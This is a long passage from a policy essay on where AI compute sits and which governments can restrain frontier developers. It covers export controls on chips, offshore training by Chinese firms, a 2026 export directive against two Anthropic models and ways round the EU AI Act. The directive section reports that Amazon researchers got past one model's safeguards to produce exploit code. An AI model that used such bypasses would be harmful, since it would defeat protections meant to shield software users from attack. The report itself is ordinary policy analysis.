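### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

The state where a data centre stands has the clearest claim over it, but the company that operates it may answer to another government. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. In 2024 they used an AI search tool to find news articles, government announcements and industry reports on data centres, supercomputers and cloud projects in 193 countries, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Few operators publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of capacity.

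American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, they operated 27%, which accounted for 56% of the value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, which accounted for 5% of the value, though the researchers think public sources understate China's share. Every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American-designed processors.

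Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over. They added the 54% on American soil to 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives about 76%. They found no operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the value, partly because many planned data centres had not yet named one. If American companies run all of those projects, the total would rise to about 93%. Including Chinese data centres missing from the data would lower it. The calculation also combines Synergy's measure of capacity with a measure of investment that includes projects not yet built.

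Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements of 2025 and much of the recent construction boom. The 48% is evidence that American operators had a large role abroad, but it may be out of date.

A government can have authority over a data centre's operator without controlling the data centre itself. Suppose an American company runs a data centre in India and the US government orders it to cut off a customer. India could order the company to keep serving that customer, and the company would then have to break one country's law. Richardson and colleagues expect governments to settle such conflicts through negotiation, as they have over American demands for data that American companies store abroad.

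Much of the foreign capacity that a developer fleeing American rules might rent would still be within the US government's reach. The developer would need an independent operator, and the researchers found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. About 12% of all the projects in the study had suffered delays, cancellations or similar setbacks, and political or regulatory trouble in the host country was one of the two most common reasons.

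### Cloud companies as enforcers

A government with power over a cloud company can use it to enforce rules on AI developers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues compare cloud companies to banks, which have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. A cloud company could secure its customers' models against theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify what customers reported, and cut off those who broke the rules.

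Much of this monitoring needs no new technology. A cloud company already knows what it bills each customer and how heavily its machines are used. It could probably use this data to tell whether a customer was training a large model or only running one, and to estimate how much computation the job used. Heim and colleagues concede that the company could not check what data went into a model, or whether the developer had run a required safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

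A developer might try to stay below a reporting threshold by splitting one training run among several cloud companies. Heim and colleagues think a well-placed threshold would make this difficult. A new generation of models typically uses about ten times as much computation as the last, so if the threshold were just above the largest existing model, the developer would need more than ten providers, each with a lot of capacity. The researchers are more worried about developers that own their data centres or have close financial ties to the company that does. Google is its own provider, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. In these cases, the developer and provider both gain from fast progress, which gives them a reason to cover for each other. The researchers suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

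Heim and colleagues also warn that the scheme could drive away the customers it is meant to monitor. If one country acted alone, even one with America's share of the cloud market, cloud companies and developers might move to places with weaker rules, and the riskiest projects would have the most reason to go. Some governments might encourage this to attract investment, as Ireland has done with low corporate tax. To prevent this, Heim and colleagues propose that a group of countries share advanced chips only with states that adopt the same oversight. They do not estimate how many customers would leave and call for research on the question, on which the conduct of Chinese developers has since provided some evidence.

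### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

Before November 2026, American export controls on advanced chips generally covered shipments to China and to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in someone else's data centre outside China.

Alibaba and ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, were training their latest language models in data centres across South-East Asia in late 2025, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Chinese companies typically leased sites that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. Training abroad had grown steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

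Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes how an unnamed Chinese developer arranged to use chips in Malaysia. The company spent more than eight weeks preparing its data and training program, because large changes would be hard to make abroad. In March 2025, four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of data in total, which could have taken months to send over the internet. The company had rented about 300 servers at a Malaysian data centre, or about 2,400 chips if each server had the usual eight. The engineers planned to train the model there and take it home.

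The developer had first rented from this data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking more strictly who used their chips, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, and the developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur. Both sides thought this might attract less scrutiny. Firms that shop for jurisdictions normally don't need to hide it, so the change suggests they were unsure how safe the arrangement was.

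The method does not suit every job. Chinese rules prevent companies from taking private data out of the country, so a developer that wants to adapt a model to a Chinese client's data has to do so in China. Companies also increasingly use Chinese chips to run finished models. According to the Financial Times report, DeepSeek trained in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans. But Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that in November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The United States bars exports of those chips to China, so if DePue is right, the companies must have rented them abroad or obtained them in breach of the controls.

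Rented capacity has become important to China as a whole. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that data centres abroad would supply about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later. About three-quarters of the foreign capacity is in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, a summary of a Deutsche Welle report. These estimates could be far off because companies often rent through intermediaries.

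This is the clearest case of compute shopping so far, and it worked for several years. But the Chinese companies were escaping a foreign government's restraint, and their own government had no reason to stop them. If a developer trained a model abroad to escape its own government's restraint, that government could still act against its headquarters, staff and bank accounts during the training. The Chinese companies also started quickly because they used data centres that others had already built and equipped.

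### The January 2025 chip rule and its replacement

The US government had nearly closed this route earlier. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set national caps on purchases for many countries. It also introduced export controls on the weights of some advanced models. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the time, told the Wall Street Journal that foreign buyers would have had to accept security conditions, which could have included a ban on serving Chinese companies.

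The rule never took full effect. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The administration issued guidance telling American companies to guard against customers who used their chips to train Chinese models. But that November the Financial Times quoted a data centre operator in Singapore as saying that training there was "all legally compliant".

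A year later the administration changed course. On 19 November 2026 a rule came into force that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from more than 20 other places, including Russia and Iran. The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

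The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 300 servers in the Malaysian case would probably have exceeded it. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked and share work, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites. It also cannot avoid the rule by installing the chips first and finding Chinese customers later, because it needs permission if it changes the use of chips it already has, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

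Exporters now have to find out who a data centre's customers are. If the operator cannot or will not tell them, the rule presumes the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also covers a customer from another country who trains a model for a Chinese company. It exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do.

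A US rule has added export controls on the countries where Chinese companies had been renting computing capacity. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter reports the sale. A similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

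Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions" (the rule, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The public can comment on the rule until 19 January. It is therefore too early to know how many Chinese training runs the rule will stop.

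The agency also took the new position that some past leases that had seemed legal had broken the older export controls. In its view, those controls already applied if a Chinese company bought the chips, even indirectly, or used more than half of a data centre's computing power from abroad. It advised companies that had broken the rules on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable.

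The host countries have mostly tried to show that they are not helping China evade the controls. Malaysia's trade ministry said the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The ministry was investigating whether chips brought into Malaysia had gone on to other countries, and its minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports. Singapore had already investigated Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, over possible false declarations about servers it sent to Malaysia.

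These steps target smuggling. Neither government announced a ban on renting chips to Chinese customers, and such a ban would be costly for Malaysia. Alibaba has six data centres in the country, and the state of Johor has become a hub for the industry because electricity is fairly cheap and undersea cables connect it to the rest of the region. China's foreign ministry called the American rule economic coercion and said China would protect its interests, so Malaysia could face pressure from both the United States and China.

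If Washington had put pressure only on Malaysia, Chinese companies could have rented chips in the next country with spare capacity, much as tankers that lost one flag registered under another. The new rule applies to data centres everywhere, which should make it harder for those companies to switch countries. Washington can apply the rule abroad because the chips are American technology wherever they are. The rule will be less effective if Chinese companies can buy enough capable chips from Chinese manufacturers, or if operators hide who their customers are. Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies.

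### Building abroad for power, money and permits

American companies also put AI data centres abroad, usually for reasons other than escaping regulation. According to Brookings, host countries offer them plentiful energy, quick permits, fast grid connections and subsidies. The Gulf states can also invest directly, which matters because several frontier developers depend on private capital. The sovereign wealth funds of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have bought stakes in AI infrastructure. The agreements that President Trump announced with both countries in May 2025 could put some of the world's most advanced computing clusters there.

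Local opposition is making some American sites harder to use. Residents object that data centres consume too much electricity and water, push up power prices and create few jobs. Voters approved local moratoriums in November, and Brookings notes that bills for statewide moratoriums have advanced with support from both parties. Some governors have turned to taxing the energy data centres use.

A moratorium on construction is a restraint, so a company that builds in Abu Dhabi because an American county refused it a permit is, in a limited sense, shopping for a jurisdiction. It is avoiding a rule on land and electricity, which it could often avoid by building in another American state. It also remains subject to American export controls and to any safety law that applies to it as a developer. The American government negotiated the Gulf agreements and controls the supply of chips there. Gulf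 data centres are therefore weak evidence that developers want to escape restraint.

A developer that had to leave the United States might still move its work to one of these sites, provided that the operator and the host state agreed and Washington could not cut off its access. Brookings warns that host states may gain leverage over American decisions if the United States comes to depend on data centres abroad, because moving them back would be slow and expensive. Gulf sites are also at risk of attack, and Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities there in March 2026. A developer that wanted only cheap power would have to weigh that risk against the savings.

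### Whether factories move to lax states

Under the pollution haven hypothesis in economics, freer trade causes polluting industries to move to countries with weak environmental rules. *Trade, Growth, and the Environment* (Copeland and Taylor, 2004), a review of the research, found little support for this hypothesis, because other costs usually matter more. It did find good support for a more modest claim, that stricter rules have some effect on where polluting firms invest and what countries trade.

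In a later review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) similarly concluded that strict rules can reduce trade, jobs and new plants in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects were small compared with general trends in production. Hanna (2010) studied American multinationals after the United States tightened its Clean Air Act. The affected companies increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%, but they did not particularly favour developing countries, where rules were probably weaker.

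One reason for the small effects is that the industries with the highest pollution control costs are often the hardest to move, as Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) found for American industries in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*. A frontier data centre is also hard to move because it needs a large power supply and a purpose-built building. This research suggests that if a safety law added a few per cent to a developer's costs, most of its data centres would stay.

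The comparison is weaker for a pause or a ban. Pollution rules usually raise production costs, whereas a pause would stop the developer's main activity, and none of these studies measured the effect of a restraint that severe. AI capacity is also growing much faster than heavy industry, so a developer could shift much of its compute within a few years by building its next sites elsewhere. It can also move a training run to another data centre without moving any equipment.

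China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining shows that computing hardware can cross borders within months when a government forbids its use and other countries will accept it. Miners earn new coins by running warehouses full of specialised chips, and China was the largest host before the ban. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the American share of the world's mining rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August of that year, and Kazakhstan's share also rose sharply. Some miners shipped their machines abroad, while others apparently stayed and mined in secret, since China again accounted for about a fifth of the world's mining by the autumn. An AI cluster would be harder to move, because mining machines need little more than cheap power and can work separately.

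### Barges and satellites

Some people have imagined putting compute outside any state's jurisdiction. In October 2023, Del Complex, an art project by Sterling Crispin that he describes as an "alternate reality corporation", announced a fictional barge with 10,000 H100 chips that would train AI models in international waters, free of regulation. Some technology news sites reported it as a real plan.

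A real computing barge would still be subject to national laws. On the high seas, it would have to follow the rules of its flag state. The owner could choose a flag of convenience, but other states could press the flag state to withdraw its flag, as they have with tankers. If the owner anchored the barge within 200 nautical miles of a coast and used it as a fixed installation, the coastal state could regulate it under the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under the convention, artificial islands also lack the legal status of natural ones, so the owner could not turn the barge into a country by declaring independence. The owner's home state would keep its authority over its own citizens and companies. The barge would also need about 14 megawatts of power, which would require regular fuel deliveries or a cable to the shore.

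Data centres in orbit are a more serious proposal. In November 2025 Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying one H100 chip, a tiny fraction of the computing capacity of a frontier cluster. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Sunlight in orbit is strong and nearly constant, but a 100-megawatt data centre would need about a quarter of a square kilometre of solar panels, as well as large radiators to get rid of the heat.

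Space law leaves less room for a haven than the law of the sea. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a state internationally responsible for what its private companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. The state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. Only a launching state can register a satellite, meaning a state that launches it, pays for or arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. If several states qualify, they decide among themselves which one registers it.

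A permissive government could try to qualify as a launching state by arranging a launch, to offer something like a flag of convenience in space. Most would find this harder than registering tankers, because a launching state is liable if the satellite causes damage on the ground. The company would still need a rocket, and the United States requires licenses for launches from its territory and for launches by American companies abroad. Once in orbit, the satellites would have to exchange data with ground stations, and each station needs its host state's permission to transmit.

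## Legal powers to stop a developer leaving or to reach it abroad

A developer that found chips, power and a willing host abroad would still have to leave its home country. In February 2026 Anders Woodruff argued in a post for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, that frontier AI companies probably cannot leave the United States. He meant moving their chips, staff, money and technology abroad to escape US government control. A company that still rented from American cloud providers would not count as having left, because the government could reach it through them.

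Woodruff's argument has five premises: the government would notice the departure, it could stop the company from exporting its chips, it could freeze the company's money, the company could not compete without what it left behind, and officials would want to use their powers. Some of the evidence on these premises is newer than Woodruff's post, including an order in June that made Anthropic switch off its two most advanced models.

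### Leaving unnoticed

Woodruff compares a frontier developer's departure to Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate, and the company would have to transfer huge sums. It would also need to move millions of chips, while smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. The developer's chips sit in data centres that officials could easily watch, and Nvidia has built technology to verify a chip's location.

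Officials would find a gradual departure harder to recognise. A developer could open offices abroad, rent more foreign data centres and train each new model further from home, with an ordinary business reason for every step. American companies already run many data centres in other countries, so one more would not stand out. The chip rule of November 2026 introduces a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but it does not apply to American buyers if the exporter reports the sale. An American developer could therefore build up capacity there and would lose this exclusion only when it moved its headquarters.

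Woodruff replies that even a slow move would provoke a backlash, and that the company would struggle to stop relying on American banks and cloud providers. The export reports would also give officials a record of where the chips went. But someone would have to recognise from that record that the company was leaving, and the company would have no reason to announce it. A gradual move is therefore the most promising way out, though it would take years, and the developer would remain under restraint in the meantime.

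### Export controls on chips and model weights

The Export Administration Regulations are the Commerce Department's rules on goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Depending on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use, an exporter may need a licence, which the department can refuse. Carrying a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner doesn't sell it. The president can change the list of controlled items without asking Congress, and violators can go to prison.

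A developer relocating to a country not covered by the existing licence requirements could legally ship its chips there until the US government intervened. Before November, exporters of advanced chips needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule added five countries.

Washington could intervene quickly. The National Law Review notes that the new rule includes a mechanism for adding countries. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on it without the public consultation a new rule normally involves. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

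No standing export control covers model weights as such, although Woodruff writes that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal. Holland & Knight report that the November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, along with a "foreign direct product" rule, which had extended American export controls to things that foreigners make with American technology. The government could still send a particular company a letter requiring a licence to export its weights, which are the clearest fit for export control law according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. But the letter would have to arrive before the company sent a copy abroad, because a licence requirement cannot bring the copy back.

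A developer could also publish its weights and then download them in another country. The regulations exempt software that has been widely disseminated, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and the developer would argue that published weights qualify. But publication would give every competitor the same model, and the developer's chips would stay behind. It would therefore do little for a company that wanted to keep its lead, though it would suit people who cared more about keeping the model in use than about owning it.

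Another possible defence is that code is speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the government's licence requirement for exporting encryption software, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was protected speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again. The panel had stressed that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The argument is harder to make for model weights, which are billions of learned numbers that nobody uses that way. A developer that won on this defence would be free to send files abroad but would still need a licence for its chips.

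### Emergency powers over money

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the law behind most American financial sanctions. Once the president has declared a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He does not need approval from Congress. A developer that left without its chips would still have to pay a foreign landlord, buy shares in a foreign company or transfer its technology to one. Woodruff points out that the president could block each of these transactions and treat any attempt to evade the block as a crime.

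The threat has to come from abroad, however, and the decision to leave would be an American company's own. Woodruff expects the government to argue that frontier AI beyond American control is such a threat, and presidents have interpreted the phrase broadly. The courts do set limits, and had recently ruled against the tariffs President Trump imposed under the act, but Woodruff considers that case different because tariffs are taxes rather than outright prohibitions. The distinction is reasonable, since the act expressly lets the president block transactions and does not mention tariffs.

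The act also exempts "informational materials" from the president's control. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that its weights are informational materials too. But the Commerce Department's export regulations lack this limit, according to Harvard Law Review, so the department might still require a licence for the weights. The exemption would not help a company get its money or chips out of the country.

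### Starting again without American assets

A developer might leave without the assets it could not take. Woodruff accepts that these powers probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but he thinks the company would then fall behind. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. Chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them to refuse the company's orders. Nearly every large international bank does business in America and would have to turn the company away to keep doing so, which would make it difficult even to pay salaries.

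Staff can leave more easily. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French developer Mistral in 2023, and the US government did not stop them. Woodruff argues that what people remember is probably too little to compete with companies that kept their code, models and chips. Mistral's case fits this argument, since its founders had to raise money and find computing power like any other newcomer. The argument would be less convincing if AI systems came to do much of the research, because a stolen or published copy of the weights would then be worth more and a lack of staff would matter less.

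The premise also assumes that the company's rivals at home keep working. They would if one developer left over a dispute with the government, but a general pause would stop every American laboratory. A group that left with a fraction of its former computing power could then overtake the companies that obeyed, even if it were slow by today's standards, as long as nobody else abroad was faster.

### Whether Washington would act

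Woodruff expects officials, Congress and most of the public to support blocking a departure. The White House called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative" in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The Biden administration wanted companies to keep at least half their computing capacity in the United States, and the Trump administration took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. Woodruff does not expect moving to a friendly country to make much difference. The United States threatened allies to make them enforce chip restrictions against China, and used sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran.

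The best evidence that the US might let a developer leave is the Trump administration's leniency over chips. It allowed sales to China and promised large quantities to the Gulf states. Woodruff gives three reasons why a developer's departure is different. Chip sales bring profits and tax revenue to the US, whereas a departing developer takes some of both away. Officials can defend the sales as a way of making other countries depend on American technology. They can also stop the sales later, but could hardly force a company to come back.

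Events since February have mostly supported him. The administration restricted access to Anthropic's models in June, and in November it restricted foreign data centres from serving Chinese companies. Officials may still have disagreed about the November rule. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats that wording as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

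If Woodruff is right, a developer cannot credibly threaten to leave the United States to avoid a federal law. It could still threaten to leave California for Texas, since none of these powers applies to a move between states. He also thinks the federal government could more easily keep a company in the country than nationalise it, because a president generally cannot seize private property without Congress's consent.

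### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. With immediate effect, the company needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, unless those employees were citizens or permanent residents.

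Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, and left its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and later reported that several less capable models had found the same ones in its tests. Anthropic had an interest in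 that result, and the government did not publish its evidence.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

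By then the company had made concessions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government more early access to new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing capacity for testing. DW reported that in the same weeks OpenAI limited its new model to vetted partners after the government asked it to, so a request could be enough to restrict a release.

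### The legal basis of the directive

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The first provision concerns particular countries, but the order covered Canadians and Germans as well as Russians. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Four members of the House of Representatives questioned the use of the second provision. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging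 technology, and whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard.

A more basic dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a customer who queries Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

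The government can answer that access lets a rival copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review finds this argument strained, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks a model's answers could arguably count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. But he doubts this would justify a ban on all foreign access unless Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers.

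No court settled these questions. Legion, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and has engineers in Canada, sued the government over the order on 23 June. Legion said in its filing that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It wanted the court to set the order aside and planned to ask for a temporary block in the meantime, as NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports. Anthropic did not join the case. Legion dropped it after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

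A developer that tried to leave could not count on the courts to help it in time. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from most ordinary judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Judges have also differed in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon. A federal court in California blocked the supply chain designation in March. In July a federal judge there "appeared unconvinced" by the government's reasons, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*. But a divided appeals court in Washington later let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic asked that court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

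The directive supports Woodruff's point about speed. One letter took two products off the world market within hours, without a vote in Congress or a hearing, and the company obeyed an order it considered wrong. R Street, a Washington think tank, objected that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This one worked because users could reach the models only through servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. The directive is weaker evidence about a company that is trying to leave, since nobody was shipping chips or sending weights abroad, and such a company would try to act before a letter arrived.

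An order like this can also encourage departures. The order shut Anthropic's foreign researchers out of the models they worked on. Rozenshtein warned that lasting controls of this kind would make it very hard for American developers to recruit abroad.

### China's claim to technology developed at home

The Chinese authorities stopped the sale of Manus after the company had moved to Singapore. They treated its technology as subject to Chinese control because the founders had first developed it in China. On this principle, a company cannot end that control by changing its registration, moving its engineers or finding a foreign buyer.

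American export law also depends partly on origin, so an American chip is still covered in Malaysia or Germany. But for software and knowledge, American officials look mainly at whether controlled technology has crossed a border or reached a foreign national. The difference matters most after a company has left. Suppose a Chinese and an American team each build a model at home, move to Singapore and agree to sell their companies to foreign buyers. China could claim authority over the Chinese team's sale because the work began in China. The US government's best opportunity to stop the American team would have come earlier, when the team sent its model weights abroad, and officials would have needed a special letter or an emergency order to block that transfer.

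China's written rules on models are now stricter too, because it banned the export of frontier models in 2026 and the United States has no standing equivalent. In practice, both governments depend on the people, companies and goods they can still reach. For China these were Manus's founders and buyer, and for the United States they are chips, banks and cloud companies.

Neither approach easily covers people who leave before they have built anything. A founder who leaves China and develops her first model in Singapore has exported no technology, and an American engineer who resigns and moves to Paris takes only his experience. China's reported travel restrictions on AI researchers address this gap more directly than any rule about technology could.

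### Reach through the European market

Europeans can set conditions on access to their market, as American prosecutors did with Binance, even though they cannot stop an American or Emirati company from training a model. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to foreign companies that supply or use an AI system whose output is used in the EU. Many foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU, whom regulators can contact and hold responsible.

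The Commission's main sanction against a developer in a haven is to restrict its models on the European market or withdraw them from it. It can also impose fines, but it would struggle to collect them from a company with no European assets.

*Red Teaming AI Policy*, by Rui-Jie Yew, Bill Marino and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, examines how companies could escape the Act while keeping their European revenue. The researchers call this "avoision", which lies between legal avoidance and illegal evasion because a company obeys the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. They looked for methods that would be legal, profitable and contrary to the Act's aims. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and add up to 17% to development costs. The first sum would be negligible for a frontier developer, but 17% of a billion-dollar project would be a strong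 incentive to avoid compliance if the estimate held at that scale.

One method is for a company to run its AI system abroad and show the results to employees there, who then make decisions about people in the EU. The company could argue that a human decision had affected those people and that nobody in the EU had used the system's output. It could also use ordinary software as the last step. In the researchers' example, several AI models label a video's speech, sound and images. A simple rule-based program then combines the labels into one, and only that final label reaches a European search service.

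According to its preamble, the Act should cover foreign providers whose output is intended for use in the EU, to prevent circumvention. The researchers think the use of an intermediary could still leave room for argument about who or what produced the output.

Companies can also use the location of their servers as a defence. When Google was sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, it argued that the law did not apply because the processing had happened on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because the photographs showed Illinois residents and had been uploaded in Illinois. Training abroad might be a better way round the Act's copyright duty. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU.

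Other methods depend on the Act's exemptions and categories. A company could describe commercial work as scientific research, which is exempt, and later use the results in products. It could release a model as open source while withholding the documentation or safety tools that others need to use it. A system for schools would face the strict rules for high-risk uses, so a company could instead market it as a general-purpose model that is useful in education.

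These are mostly predictions. When the paper appeared in 2025, the Act was too new for much evidence of how companies would respond, so the researchers relied on comparisons with other industries. Several of the methods would also be little use to a frontier developer. The open-source exemption for general-purpose models excludes models that pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, and a company that sells direct access to a chatbot cannot put an employee between the model and millions of European users.

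The human intermediary would work better for a developer that did not release its best model. A developer in a haven could use the model to design a drug or a machine part, have its own scientists check the design, and sell the finished product in Europe. The EU could regulate the product, but it would have a weak claim to regulate the model that designed it. As the developer earned more from such products, losing access to European chatbot users would matter less to it.

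### When the home state does not want the restraint

A frontier developer's home state has the strongest legal powers over it, but these help other states only when the home state wants the restraint enforced. If Congress ordered a pause and the president supported it, American companies would find it very hard to continue abroad with their chips and money. The same powers would keep developers in the United States, where they would be free to continue, if Washington decided against a pause. A European or Asian government that considered the work too dangerous could not use American export controls to stop it.

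Governments have so far used these powers mainly to keep technology from foreigners. China's objection to Manus was not about the safety of its agents. A safety concern prompted the June directive, but the order restricted who could use the models, and Anthropic could keep training new ones.

Exit controls can also keep a cautious developer in a country that is pressing it to be less careful. If Anthropic had wanted to move to Berlin to protect its limits on military use, the US government could have used its powers over chips and payments to keep the company in the United States. A state that wants to stop a project supported by the host government therefore has to change that government's decision or disable the project.

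## Proposals to penalise host states, and attacks on data centres already seen

Researchers have proposed ways to make a government stop sheltering an AI project, from import bans to air strikes. Most of these proposals have not been put into practice. The main exception is control over chips, since the American rule of November 2026 already threatens the chip supply of data centres that serve Chinese companies. Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but it was not trying to restrain AI.

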